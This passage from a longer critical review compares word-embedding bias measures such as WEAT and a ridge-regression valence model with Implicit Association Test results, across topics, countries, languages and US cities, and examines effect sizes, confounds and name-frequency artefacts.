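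Caliskan et al. describe the word2vec effects as large in every test except the one on age. But the effect size for the test on ethnic names was 0.58, well below the conventional threshold of 0.8 for a large effect. The 2016 version of the paper reported significant effects in every test, but it covered only six of the eight IATs. The team later added the other two, including the test on age.

Their explanation is that the names are rare. The Google News text is roughly a tenth the size of the web crawl behind GloVe, so an uncommon name appears in it only a few times, and its vector depends on what those few articles were about. This adds noise that spreads out the association scores within each group of names. The effect size d is the average difference divided by this spread, so d shrinks even if the average difference stays the same. The age test is especially vulnerable to this noise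 because it has only eight names per group, including rare ones such as Wilbert and Mortimer.

The other results fit this account. The career test also uses names, but common ones, and its effect rose slightly, from 1.81 to 1.89. But the team reports no direct check, such as whether the rarest names had the most erratic scores. The two embeddings also differ in algorithm and type of text. In a news story, a name like Ethel or Brad usually refers to a particular person in particular circumstances, which may matter as much as how often the name appears.

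Rare names shrank the embedding's effect but may have enlarged the IAT's. Even in the larger web crawl, 18 of the 50 African-American names from the 1998 IAT were too infrequent to use, and Caliskan and colleagues removed 18 European-American names at random to keep the groups equal. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz had noted that the White students in their experiment were less familiar with the African-American names. Because people tend to like what is familiar, this could have produced some of the preference that the test measured.

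Using word2vec instead of GloVe does not bring the effect sizes closer to the IAT's. Across the eight tests, the word2vec effect sizes have a correlation of −0.18 with the IAT's, about the same as the GloVe effect sizes do. The correlation between the word2vec and GloVe effect sizes is 0.66, so the two embeddings agree with each other considerably better than either agrees with the IAT.

### Whether the two effect sizes are comparable

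Under their table of results, Caliskan and colleagues warn against directly comparing the two tests' values of d, since the WEAT's is computed over words and the IAT's over people. *Social biases in word embeddings and their relation to human cognition*, a later book chapter by Caliskan and Lewis, repeats the warning and reprints the eight pairs without the résumé rows. The chapter is less consistent, since it also introduces the WEAT as an estimate that researchers can compare with a group's IAT effect size.

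The scales also have different limits. A WEAT d cannot exceed 2, because its divisor includes the difference between the two groups of words. If the divisor were the spread within each group, as in the usual Cohen's d, the flower result of 1.50 would be about 2.3 and the career result of 1.81 would be more than 4. The WEAT column therefore greatly understates the differences between strong effects.

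The figures in the IAT column were calculated in two ways. Those from 1998 use logarithms of response times, and those from the website use milliseconds. In milliseconds, the 1998 effect for instruments, for example, would be 1.37 instead of 1.66. The figures also depend on which published test is chosen. The figure of 1.17 for ethnic names appears to be the average of two results from 1998, 1.30 for men's names and 1.03 for women's. Nosek and colleagues found 0.88 among the 60,197 people who took a version with names on the website. Their age test gave 1.42 with names but 0.99 with photographs of faces.

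An IAT's procedure can affect its result more than its topic does. In the 1998 experiment on flowers and instruments, d (measured in units of the spread of the response times) was 2.30 for students who did the compatible combination first and 0.78 for those who did it second. That gap is wider than the range of the IAT column, 0.72 to 1.66.

The warning doesn't fully explain the correlation of −0.14. Two measures can have different units and still correlate perfectly, as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit do. But a higher number in each column has to mean a stronger association from one test to the next. Neither column quite meets this condition, because each d also depends on how much the people or the words vary.

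### An earlier study based on word counts

Five years before the WEAT, a British and Australian team obtained a much higher correlation with a simpler method. In *Modelling the IAT*, Lynott, Kansal and colleagues (2012) collected 16 IATs with 1,825 participants in total. These covered topics such as race, obesity, gender, alcohol and doping in sport, and included the 1998 tests on flowers and instruments. The team used Google's counts of word sequences rather than vectors. The counts cover sequences of up to five words in about a trillion words of web text.

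For each IAT they counted how often a category word such as "flower" occurred near each attribute word such as "nice", in either order and with at most three words in between. They added the counts for the compatible pairings (flower with positive words, insect with negative ones) and divided the sum by the total for the incompatible pairings. A ratio above 1 means the compatible pairings are more common in text. The raw ratios ranged from 0.2 to 7.3.

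Across the 16 tests, these ratios correlated at 0.78 with the size of the IAT effects. When the counts were replaced by their logarithms, which reduce the influence of very frequent words, the correlation was 0.77. Either version accounts for about 60 per cent of the variation in IAT effect size.

This result is odd next to −0.14, because Caliskan and colleagues had found raw co-occurrence weaker than vectors in their pilot work. The most likely reason is the choice of tests, since it is easier to predict which effects are large when they vary widely. The IAT effects in the 2012 study ranged from −0.49, a reversed effect, to 3.65, with a standard deviation of 1.07. The standard deviation of the eight effects in the 2017 study is 0.33.

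The figure of 0.78 also has weaknesses. The 16 tests come from only seven sources, and several cover the same topic, so they are not 16 independent cases. The obesity tests, which supplied 1,032 of the participants, used a paper version of the IAT scored by the number of correct answers in 20 seconds. The method uses one word for each category, while the WEAT uses a list, so a single ambiguous label can distort the result.

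### What the agreement says about the IAT

The two teams drew nearly opposite conclusions from similar findings. Caliskan and colleagues write that their results "add to the credence of the IAT", because a very different method reproduced the IAT's findings. Lynott and colleagues argue that if word counts can predict IAT effects, the test may reflect shallow associations people picked up from language rather than deeply held personal attitudes.

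The claim that the embedding results lend credence to the IAT is compatible with the warning about effect sizes, because it requires agreement only in direction. Embeddings involve no key presses or practice effects, so when they yield the same associations, the IAT results are unlikely to be mere products of the sorting procedure. But the agreement supports the IAT only as a measure of associations that are common in a culture, and its users often want more than that. An embedding built from the text of millions of writers provides no evidence about whether one person's IAT score reveals that person's attitude.

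Lynott and colleagues' argument also goes beyond their data. A correlation between tests can't show what happens in a participant's head, and they acknowledge that biases may shape language as well as the reverse. Lynott has since worked with a different team on *Testing for the Role of Linguistic Distributional Knowledge* (Porshnev, Wingfield and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether word representations from a range of language models can account for bias in single responses to the gender–career IAT. It used 4.7 million responses from 42,849 people, so its conclusions don't depend on a handful of tests.

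Differences between groups of participants are a problem for both interpretations. On the website's IAT with ethnic names, White respondents had a d of 1.04 and Black respondents had a d of 0.28. A single embedding gives only one value, which can't match both. Caliskan and Lewis suggest that the two groups may live in partly separate communities and so hear and read different language. Personal attitudes and experience could also produce the gap. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need text from each community as well as its members' IAT scores.

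## Embedding scores compared with large collections of IAT responses

Eight IATs are too few to establish whether a stronger association in text goes with a stronger one in people. Bhatia and Walasek used 95 IATs, with about 200,000 complete responses from Project Implicit, the organisation that runs the public IAT website. The topics include dogs and cats, astrology and science, television and books, Denzel Washington and Tom Cruise, and the Red Sox and the Yankees. All 95 tests are evaluative. Participants also answered direct questions about the same topics, so Bhatia and Walasek could check whether text agrees better with people's response times or with their stated opinions.

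Each case is one pair of topics, with D scores averaged within each IAT, which removes the differences between participants. The text scores came from word2vec vectors trained on news articles. These include vectors for phrases as well as single words, which helps with targets such as "Burger King" and "free will".

Their first predictor was the WEAT, with the pleasant and unpleasant words from the 1998 IAT. They subtracted one target's mean association score from the other's but did not divide by a standard deviation, because they found that dividing obscured differences between IATs. The scores accounted for 13 per cent of the variation in average D scores (R² = 0.13, a correlation of about 0.36).

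They then replaced the attribute words with words from a set of valence norms, in which people had rated 13,915 words from 1 (unpleasant) to 9 (pleasant). The ten highest-rated and ten lowest-rated words predicted the IAT results poorly. Lists of 100 and 1,000 words at each end did better, and the whole set, split into positive and negative halves of 6,957 words each, did best (R² = 0.20). The ten-word lists may have done poorly because extreme words tend to share a topic. The two lowest-rated words are "pedophile" and "rapist", and a target's distance from words like these probably depends on how often it appears in crime reports as well as on how much people like it.

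### A regression trained on rated words

In a WEAT every attribute word counts equally. The calculation amounts to drawing one line through the vector space, from the average unpleasant word to the average pleasant one, and scoring each target by its direction along that line. Bhatia and Walasek's most successful method, the Valence Estimation Model, uses regression to find a better line:

1. Take the 13,915 rated words. Each has a rating, V, and a vector of 300 numbers, w₁ to w₃₀₀.
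2. Find the weights β that best predict the ratings from the vectors, using the same weights for every word: V = β₀ + β₁w₁ + β₂w₂ + … + β₃₀₀w₃₀₀. Bhatia and Walasek used ridge regression, which penalises large weights so that the formula does not fit the quirks of individual words.
3. Test the formula on words left out of the fitting. They divided the words into ten parts and predicted the ratings in each part from the other nine. The average R² was 0.62.
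4. Fit the formula again on all the words, and use it to predict a rating for each target word in an IAT. Average the predictions within each of the two categories.
5. Subtract one category's average from the other's.

In an invented example, the formula predicts a rating of 6.8 for "dogs" and 6.1 for "cats", a difference of 0.7 in favour of dogs. Only the final step uses IAT results, when a second regression tests whether these differences predict the D scores.

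They did so with an R² of 0.26, twice the figure for the original WEAT. The correlation was 0.51, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.65. The degrees of freedom imply 93 IATs, so two of the 95 evidently dropped out. The interval includes the WEAT's correlation of 0.36, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. GloVe vectors gave the same general pattern.

Bhatia and Walasek also trained the model on ratings of other emotional qualities: arousal, anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. All of these predicted the IAT results less well than valence did, as one would expect if an evaluative IAT measures how good or bad things seem to people rather than how exciting or frightening they seem.

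The model's vectors come from text, but people's deliberate ratings determine which directions in the vector space count as positive.

### Words and pictures

The predictions were much better for IATs that used words (R² = 0.55, r = 0.74) than for IATs that used pictures (R² = 0.12, r = 0.35). Pictures have no word vectors, so Bhatia and Walasek had to look up the category labels instead, such as "old_people" and "young_people" for photographs of old and young faces in an IAT on age.

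In two of the picture tests, the model predicted a preference for Pepsi over Coke and for old people over young people, but participants showed the opposite preferences. Bhatia and Walasek suspect that the first error comes from the other meanings of "coke", a drug and a fuel made from coal, which would both make the word's single vector more negative. They attribute the second error to using a single rare phrase for each group.

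Adding words that participants had supplied for the picture tests raised the overall R² from 0.26 to 0.32. The researchers tried this only after seeing the first results, so they left it out of the main analysis, but the increase suggests that part of the gap comes from poor labels. Even with better labels, picture IATs would lack one advantage of word IATs, in which participants and the embedding are tested on the same items.

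### IAT scores and self-reports

Participants had answered 11 kinds of direct question about each pair of topics. Nine were about their own attitudes, such as liking, gut reactions and overall preference, and two were about how other people, or the culture in general, regard the topics. Bhatia and Walasek compared how well these answers and the model predicted the average D scores.

| Predictors of the average D score | R² |
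|---|---|
| WEAT with the 1998 words | 0.13 |
| Stated preference | 0.24 |
| Valence Estimation Model | 0.26 |
| Stated preference and the model | 0.41 |
| All 11 self-reports | 0.26 (adjusted) |
| All 11 self-reports and the model | 0.37 (adjusted) |

The adjusted figures include a deduction for the number of predictors, since adding predictors raises R² even when they are useless.

Bhatia and Walasek conclude that language predicts implicit attitudes better than any single self-report does. The regression model did, but only by 0.26 to 0.24, a margin far too small to matter with so few tests. The WEAT predicted the D scores about half as well as asking people which of the two things they prefer.

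The combined results are better evidence for a link between text and the IAT. Adding the model to stated preference raised R² by 0.17, so most of what the model predicts is not already in people's answers. When all 11 self-reports were in the regression, only the model remained significant after correction for multiple tests. This is partly because the self-reports overlap, so each explains less variation once the others are included.

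They also ran the comparison in the other direction, using the model to predict each self-report. Of the 11 regressions, only the three for gut reactions, negative thoughts and cultural attitudes were significant. The highest R², for participants' beliefs about cultural attitudes, was 0.13, half the figure for D scores.

A factor analysis, which sorts variables into groups that vary together, put the nine personal self-reports in one group, the two about other people in a second, and the D score and the model's predictions in a third. Bhatia and Walasek call this "unequivocal evidence" that associations in language track implicit attitudes. That seems too strong, because the D score correlates almost as well with stated preference (about 0.49, the square root of 0.24) as with the model (0.51). The nine self-reports measure nearly the same thing, so they will form their own group, and the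 D score will be grouped with whatever else it correlates with.

Charlesworth and Cunningham (2024), in *Echoes of Culture*, reached a similar conclusion with a broader range of texts. They correlated the implicit and explicit attitudes of about 100,000 English-speaking Americans toward 55 topics, such as rich and poor, dogs and cats, and love and money, with the positions of those topics in word embeddings. The embeddings came from contemporary English, English books from the past 200 years, and texts in 53 other languages. In contemporary English, the embeddings correlated strongly with the implicit measures but not with the explicit ones. The strong correlations with implicit attitudes persisted across the two centuries of books and in most of the other languages.

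Both studies found that text predicts average IAT results better than it predicts average self-reports. They differ slightly on the self-reports, because Bhatia and Walasek found a weak relation with some of them. The two findings may not be fully independent. Both studies used large samples of American or mostly online volunteers and covered overlapping topics, and if they shared participants, the second study would partly repeat the first.

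The results from historical and foreign-language texts also limit what the correlations can mean. Few participants can have read much nineteenth-century prose, and they would not have understood most of the 53 languages, so they cannot have picked up their associations directly from those texts. More likely, some evaluations are old and widespread. People in many societies have presumably long written more warmly about love than about money. If so, a high correlation across topics can come largely from evaluations that most societies share, and does not necessarily show that an embedding has captured the attitudes of the particular people who took the IAT.

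### Evidence that embeddings also match explicit judgements

Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, compared publicly available embeddings with survey data on how people see certain kinds of person, and found that the two matched closely on average. These surveys record deliberate judgements, as do the stereotype ratings that matched Garg and colleagues' occupation scores.

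Bhatia and Walasek's own model is a further example, with an R² of 0.62 for explicit ratings of words left out of the fitting but only 0.26 for IAT results. They explain that most of the rated words are ordinary and uncontroversial, so people's automatic reactions and considered opinions coincide. A comparison can show which of the two the text follows only on topics where they differ, as they may for gay and straight people. The wide range of the ratings must also help, since "vacation" and "rapist" are easier to tell apart than dogs and cats.

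For most words, embeddings predict both implicit and explicit attitudes, so they do not measure implicit attitudes alone. The evidence that they are more closely linked with the IAT than with explicit measures comes from a few dozen pairs of topics, many of which people have reasons to be guarded about.

Culture may account for this closer link. The model's predictions were better for topics on which participants felt cultural pressure to think in a certain way, and Bhatia and Walasek suggest that the IAT and the text both contain cultural biases that people can't easily describe. Nosek and Hansen, in *The associations in our heads belong to us*, had tested a related idea in 158 samples with 107,709 participants. IAT scores were related to people's knowledge of their culture's evaluations, but their own explicit attitudes accounted for the relation. This counts against the view that the IAT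 merely measures knowledge of what other people think. The associations could still come from culture, because Nosek and Hansen also suggest that people can't access through introspection the associations they form through experience in a culture, in which case they couldn't report them as cultural knowledge.

### Endorsed beliefs in the text

Wang, Xue and Greenwald (2019), in *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?*, object that the WEAT measures a mixture of explicit and implicit bias. A sentence such as "wasps are horrible" may express a considered opinion, and an embedding trained on millions of such sentences will place "wasp" near unpleasant words.

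They tried to separate explicit from implicit associations by sorting sentences from Wikipedia and social media in English and Chinese. A sentence counted as explicit if it applied a pleasant or unpleasant word to the name of a category, as in "flowers are beautiful". It counted as implicit if it applied the word to a member of the category, as in "roses are beautiful", because an IAT also presents members of categories. Software classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative, and they averaged the results.

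In both English collections, the explicit sentences favoured African Americans over European Americans, while the implicit sentences favoured European Americans. Wang and colleagues then ran the WEAT on each complete collection and again after removing the explicit sentences. The score changed significantly in most cases, and more for ethnic groups and countries than for flowers and weapons.

The results show that a WEAT score depends on which sentences the text includes. They show less convincingly that the method separates explicit from implicit bias, because someone who writes "roses are beautiful" is stating an opinion as deliberately as someone who writes "flowers are beautiful". The two kinds of sentence may also come from different contexts. In an encyclopaedia, a sentence containing "African American" is often about a group and its history, while one containing a first name is about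 an individual. Wang and colleagues also found that the WEAT on the reduced text did not always agree with their sentence-based measure of implicit bias.

Researchers also use "implicit" in two senses. In a person, it usually means automatic, or at least not deliberately reported. In a text, it can mean that the writer never states the association outright, as when news reports mention a group mostly alongside crime. Durrheim and colleagues use the second sense when they argue that embeddings can identify subtle biases that people may not communicate explicitly. *Associations Measured, Stereotypes Conveyed* (2025) tests for implicit associations in this sense, and reports that survey participants given texts from an earlier study of ethnic stigma had impressions in line with the embedding measures. Readers can evidently pick up such associations, but this doesn't show whether the writers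 held them automatically or endorsed them.

The comparisons with self-reports partly answer the objection. If embeddings mainly recorded opinions that people endorse, they should predict self-reports at least as well as they predict IAT scores, and in both large studies they did not. But a participant who privately prefers one group may deny it in a questionnaire and still reveal it in response times and perhaps in writing.

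Hauser and Schwarz (2022), in *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep*, studied words that people have no strong opinion about. People rate the verb "cause" as neutral (5.1 on a scale from 1 to 9), but the nouns that most often follow it include "death", "problems", "damage" and "pain". If endorsed beliefs produce both the pattern in text and the automatic reaction, a word like this should produce no reaction.

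The study used four verbs that usually appear with negative words ("cause", "commit", "ease" and "peddle") and four that usually appear with positive words ("gain", "guarantee", "restore" and "provide"). It tested them with evaluative priming because an IAT would have needed a natural opposite for each verb. Participants saw a verb for 200 milliseconds, then judged as quickly as they could whether the next item was positive or negative. A verb with negative associations should speed up judgements of negative items.

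In the first experiment, 78 students recognised nouns faster after verbs that usually appear with words of the same tone, positive or negative. Negative nouns took 659 milliseconds on average after verbs that usually appear with negative words, and 675 after verbs that usually appear with positive words. Positive nouns took 655 and 629 milliseconds, in the same order. The second experiment tested 89 students with pictures and found larger differences. Negative pictures took 582 milliseconds after the first kind of verb and 628 after the second, while positive pictures took 613 and 576. Control verbs that had the same ratings but did not usually appear with positive or negative words did not produce the effect in either experiment.

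The controls are important because the two groups of verbs had different ratings. The difference was not significant (p = 0.11), but a comparison of eight words could easily miss a real difference. The control verbs had matching ratings and showed no such effect, so small differences in meaning are an unlikely explanation.

Hauser and Schwarz conclude that the words a word usually appears with may be enough to produce an implicit bias. Their experiments support this more directly than a correlation across topics does, but they tested only eight verbs and did not change what participants read. Neutral verbs also differ greatly from social groups, about which people have opinions, experiences and reasons to be careful. The study makes it plausible that some automatic associations come from language without the person first endorsing a belief, but it does not show how much of a race or gender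 IAT score arises this way.

### Liking and specific beliefs

Most of the tests above concern attitudes, meaning how positively people regard something. Beliefs, or stereotypes, link a group with a particular trait, such as being athletic. In a questionnaire, people can easily say that a group is athletic without liking it more. Indirect measures seem to separate attitudes from beliefs less well than questionnaires do.

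*Implicit Stereotypes Reflect Implicit Attitudes*, a conference poster by Kurdi, Ryan and Banaji (2017), reports that White Americans taking IATs associated White people with "athletic" and Black people with "wimpy", the reverse of a well-known American stereotype. They apparently paired the positive trait with their own group. Across three studies, IAT scores for attitudes and for stereotypes were highly correlated.

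Kurdi, Mann, Charlesworth and Banaji (2019) found in *The relationship between implicit intergroup attitudes and beliefs* that people's scores on attitude IATs correlated with their scores on belief IATs about the same groups. They also tested for this relationship in text, using word embeddings to measure how close a range of social groups lay to positive and negative words and to words for warmth and competence. Groups that lay closer to positive words also tended to lie closer to words for both traits.

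The text result supports a finding about the IAT but doesn't reproduce any particular IAT score. One weakness is that "friendly" and "competent" are themselves positive words, so some correlation between the two sets of distances is almost inevitable. The IAT has the same problem when one trait is more pleasant than the other, as "athletic" is more pleasant than "wimpy". To measure a specific belief with either method, a researcher needs traits that are equally positive, or the score may largely measure liking.

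### Response times in the gender–career IAT

The analysis of 95 topics uses one number from each IAT. *Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations* (Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues, 2025 or later) instead examines the words within a single IAT. It comes from the same group as the 2026 study of single responses. The study began with 1,425,903 adults in the United States and Britain who had taken the gender–career test between 2005 and 2021. After exclusions, mostly of people who had recently taken another IAT, 802,070 remained.

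They calculated the mean response time for each pairing of a stimulus word with a category word (such as "Rebecca" with "career"), separately for the two countries and for the stereotypical and counter-stereotypical blocks. They first predicted these times from a baseline of country, word frequency, number of letters and number of syllables. They then added the distance between the two words in one language model to see whether it improved the prediction.

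They repeated this with 675 variants of four kinds of model. N-gram models use counts of words that occur close together. Count vectors, including GloVe, turn such counts into a vector for each word. Word2vec models learn vectors by predicting words from their neighbours. For the large language models, which were versions of Llama and Mistral, they used the fixed vectors for words and parts of words rather than answers to questions.

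| Kind of model | Variants | Mean absolute correlation | Best absolute correlation | Variants that passed all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram | 60 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 8 |
| Count vectors, including GloVe | 183 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 49 |
| Word2vec | 360 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 106 |
| Large language models | 72 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 36 |

Porshnev and colleagues report that 48 per cent of the variants significantly improved on the baseline. This doesn't fit their figures for the four kinds of model, which range from 30 to 47 per cent and come to about 33 per cent overall. The last column of the table uses a stricter standard. The team randomly split the participants into two halves, and a variant passed only if it clearly improved the prediction in both halves, and in the same direction. Of the 675 variants, 199 (29 per cent) met this standard.

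The highest correlation, 0.659, came from the smallest version of Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters. But a word2vec model with only 100 numbers per word, trained on British television subtitles, reached 0.597 and, by one measure, added slightly more to the baseline than Llama 2 did. Among the models the team trained, those built on 200 million words of subtitles did better on average than those built on 2 billion words of web text. Subtitles are closer to everyday speech, which may matter more here than the amount of text.

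The team reported these correlations as absolute values, without their minus signs. They had predicted positive correlations, with slower responses to words that lie further apart. Most of the simpler models produced them, but the large language models and GloVe consistently produced negative ones. The Llama 2 correlation is therefore presumably −0.659, which would mean that people responded faster to pairs that were further apart in the model. Using absolute values counts this as a success, but the result shows only that the distances contain information about response times, not that the model's associations resemble people's.

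Porshnev and colleagues considered whether the companies' efforts to reduce bias in their language models had reversed the sign of the correlation. They rejected this as the main reason because GloVe, which had no such training, showed the same pattern. They then pointed out that participants responded faster to names than to ordinary nouns, and that the large language models placed names at smaller distances than nouns. Taken at face value, though, smaller distances and faster responses would produce a positive correlation, so the negative sign remains unexplained.

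The difference between names and nouns also shows why these correlations are not comparable with the 0.51 from the 95 topics. Bhatia and Walasek predicted D scores, which largely cancel out the difficulty of the words because the same words appear under both pairings. Porshnev and colleagues predicted the response times themselves. A model can do this well by distinguishing quick words from slow ones, even if it has no information about whether people find "Rebecca" harder to sort when "female" shares a key with "career". To test for that, researchers would have to predict the difference between a word's response times under the two pairings.

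The large number of participants doesn't solve this problem. It makes each mean response time very precise, and correlations in one half of the sample almost exactly matched those in the other. But both halves saw the same names and the same career and family words. The best of the 675 variants may have done best partly because it happened to fit these particular words, and only a test with different words could show how much that mattered.

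## Comparisons between countries and between cities

Embedding measures and IAT scores can correlate highly across topics simply because most societies share certain preferences, such as love over money. Researchers test whether text also reflects differences between societies by comparing places on a single topic. If embeddings capture the associations people hold in each place, places with stronger associations in their text should also have higher average IAT scores.

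### One IAT and 25 languages

Lewis and Lupyan made this comparison for countries in *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages* (2020). They used the gender–career IAT, on which a higher D score means a stronger association of men with career and women with family. Their data came from 657,335 people in 39 countries who took the test on the Project Implicit website between 2005 and 2016. Americans made up 83 per cent of the sample, and the median country had 1,145 participants. The average D score was positive in every country. Lewis and Lupyan adjusted the scores for participants' age and sex and for the order of the blocks, averaged them by country, and grouped the countries by dominant language.

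Lewis and Lupyan based the text scores on fastText, a variant of word2vec, with one set of vectors trained on Wikipedia and another on film and television subtitles. Native speakers translated the IAT's eight career words and eight family words. First names have no real translations, so the researchers replaced the IAT's names with eight male words (such as "man" and "he") and eight female words. They then calculated a WEAT effect size for each language.

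The language scores from subtitles (20 languages) had a correlation of 0.50 with the IAT averages, and those from Wikipedia (25 languages) had a correlation of 0.48. With so few languages, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, from 0.08 to 0.77 for subtitles and from 0.11 to 0.74 for Wikipedia, so the true relation could be strong or barely present. Neighbouring languages such as Danish, Swedish and Norwegian also share much of their history, so there are effectively fewer than 25 independent cases.

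Wikipedia articles are often translations, which makes languages look more alike than they would in their speakers' own writing. When Lewis and Lupyan used only articles originally written in each language, the correlation rose to 0.60. Participants' stated associations were not significantly correlated with those in the text (−0.08 for subtitles and 0.34 for Wikipedia), in line with the studies across topics.

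All participants took the IAT in English, whatever their own language. Lewis and Lupyan argue that this makes their test conservative, since it should hide effects of the local language. But the participants from Indonesia or Poland, whose native languages are unknown, were people who could read English and chose to visit an American website.

Countries with older populations had higher IAT scores, even after adjustment for each participant's own age. Across the 25 languages, IAT scores correlated with median age at 0.61, more strongly than with either text source. The published figures imply that, with median age held constant, the correlation between text and IAT scores is about 0.4 for both text sources.

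Lewis and Lupyan also counted how many of 20 occupations have separate male and female forms in each language, as with "waiter" and "waitress". This proportion correlated at 0.57 with IAT scores. They take this as a hint that language shapes associations, because word forms change slowly and writers have to use them whatever their opinions. However, grammatical gender is even more fixed, and speakers of languages that have it did not score significantly higher on the IAT than speakers of other languages.

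### British and American English

Comparing two varieties of one language avoids the problem of translation. Lewis and Lupyan trained embeddings on equal amounts of British and American text and examined 31 IATs on topics such as tradition and progress, or lawyers and politicians. They predicted that associations stronger in American than in British text would also be stronger among American participants. They explored 15 per cent of the data and registered their analysis plan before receiving the rest.

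The result weakly supported the prediction. Across the 31 tests, the difference between the two varieties of text correlated at 0.30 with the difference between the two groups of participants, accounting for about 9 per cent of the variation. The usual formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.06 to 0.59. The main text instead reports a regression on individual responses, which is significant (t = −2.88). This regression differs from the registered analysis, but Lewis and Lupyan say the two gave consistent results.

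The British data are thin, with 1,522 responses (about 49 per topic) against 25,523 from the United States, which may have lowered the correlation.

### Women's share of science and engineering graduates

The country data allow a direct comparison of the two methods because Lewis and Lupyan checked both against the same UNESCO figures, women's percentage of graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A negative correlation means that women's share was lower where the stereotype was stronger.

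| Measure | Cases | Correlation with women's share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAT average | 33 countries | −0.54 | −0.75 to −0.24 |
| Stated association | 33 countries | 0.14 | −0.21 to 0.46 |
| Career and family words, subtitles | 18 languages | −0.55 | −0.81 to −0.11 |
| Career and family words, Wikipedia | 22 languages | −0.19 | −0.57 to 0.25 |
| Occupation words, subtitles | 17 languages | −0.26 | −0.66 to 0.25 |
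| Occupation words, Wikipedia | 22 languages | −0.53 | −0.78 to −0.14 |

The IAT and the subtitle embeddings did equally well, while the Wikipedia embeddings showed no reliable relation. In their discussion, Lewis and Lupyan cite only the −0.55 and call it compelling evidence that associations in language are related to real-world consequences. The Wikipedia result makes that claim hard to accept as it stands.

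Whether subtitles or Wikipedia does better depends on the measure. Subtitles did better on the career–family scores, perhaps because they consist of dialogue, much of it about families and work, while an encyclopaedia mostly records facts about notable people and things. The two sources also rank languages differently, with a correlation of only 0.51 between their career–family scores. But Wikipedia did well and subtitles did not in the last two rows of the table, where Lewis and Lupyan measured how strongly 20 occupation words lean towards either sex.

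Most likely, all four text-based figures are imprecise estimates of a moderate relation. Their intervals overlap widely, and the subtitle analyses lack several languages, including Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. A researcher who used only one corpus and one word list could have reported either a clear success or a failure, depending on the choice. Using the IAT did not involve choosing a corpus, although it too was only one test with one set of words.

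### National wealth

Richer countries may have both stronger stereotypes in their text and fewer women in science, without either causing the other. Napp (2023), in *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language*, measured associations of men with career, mathematics and science in about 80 languages. She matched each language with the country that contributes most to its Wikipedia. Across 63 countries, the scores, combined over the three stereotypes and two text sources, correlated at 0.54 with national income per person and 0.67 with an index of individualism. In web text, for example, the career–family score was 0.042 for American English and −0.003 for Bengali, which was matched with Bangladesh.

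Napp did not compare her scores with the IAT, so her study extends the text analysis in the earlier work without replicating its main result. She repeated the earlier finding that scores depend on the source of the text. Her Wikipedia and web scores correlated at 0.59 overall, and at only 0.42 for the science stereotype alone.

Part of the relation with wealth could come from the method. Poorer countries tend to produce less online text, and vectors trained on less text are noisier, which can hide an association. Napp acknowledges that the volume of text may vary with development. The word lists also began as American IAT materials, and she relied on a translation tool. Her results held when she looked only at OECD members, which are mostly rich countries, and when she controlled for continent and language family, so these problems probably don't account for the whole pattern.

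Wealth is also correlated with the outside statistic. According to PsyPost's *Study finds societal affluence is linked to wider gender gaps*, Uunk and Li found that the gap between men and women in science and engineering degrees was wider in richer countries and grew as countries became richer. The correlation of −0.55 could therefore partly reflect wealth. This is less of a concern for the link between text and the IAT, because Lewis and Lupyan report that the language scores still predicted IAT results after they controlled for national income and median age.

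*Gender differences in body dissatisfaction* (2026) found that countries with a stronger career–family stereotype in Project Implicit data also tended to have text that linked beauty more closely with women. In the same countries, girls were more likely than boys to believe that they lacked talent, according to PISA, an international survey of school pupils. The three measures use very different methods, so a flaw in any one of them is unlikely to explain their agreement. But the associations with beauty and with lack of talent were also stronger in more developed countries, so development could again be the common cause.

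### Tweets from 214 American cities

Comparisons within one country remove most differences in language and national wealth. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions* (2022), used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. Most areas had too little text for a good embedding of their own, so the team trained a word2vec model on about a million tweets from all the areas, then continued training it separately on 500,000 tweets from each. They repeated this five times and averaged the results.

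For each area they ran the WEAT with the European-American and African-American names and the pleasant and unpleasant words from the 2017 study. A higher score means that the White names lay closer to pleasant words than the Black names did. They compared the scores with the area's average result on the race IAT and with four other measures:

- how much more warmly IAT participants said they felt towards White people than towards Black people
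- racial resentment among White respondents to a national survey
- opposition to affirmative action among White respondents to the same survey
- residential segregation

The table gives standardised regression coefficients. Those in the first row are the same as ordinary correlations, and each later row gives the coefficients after one kind of adjustment. The standard controls were poverty, education, population size and density, the rural share of households, and region.

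| Adjustment | Race IAT | Difference in stated warmth | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.23 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Standard controls | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| Black share of population | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Relative frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

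All the coefficients in the first two rows are statistically significant. With the standard controls, the IAT results alone would have shown a modest but solid link between local language and local bias. But three of the other four measures had the opposite relationship, with less resentment, less opposition to affirmative action and less segregation where the text seemed more biased. After the team controlled for how often Black names appeared in an area's tweets relative to White names, no coefficient was significant.

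Van Loon and colleagues conclude that the WEAT was only a noisy measure of how rare Black names were. That fits the IAT result, where about three-quarters of the relation disappeared. It fits the segregation result less well, because the coefficient of −0.12 is the same as after the standard controls, and just missing significance does not make it zero.

The odd signs probably result from differences in who lives in each area. Black names are rare on Twitter in areas where few Black people live, and these areas have high WEAT scores. The IAT and warmth averages include participants of every race, and Black participants show much less preference for White people. Areas with few Black residents therefore tend to have higher averages even if White attitudes are the same everywhere. The resentment and affirmative action averages include only White respondents, so this effect doesn't apply to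 them.

### How rare words drift towards negative words

A name's frequency should not affect its pleasantness score, but Van Loon and colleagues give two reasons why it does. People use positive words more often than negative ones, so the unpleasant words in a WEAT tend to be rarer than the pleasant ones. Embedding algorithms also tend to place words of similar frequency near one another, whatever they mean. A rare name therefore lies closer to other rare words, which are more often negative. If Black names are rarer than White names, they get a less pleasant score even when people write about both groups in the same way.

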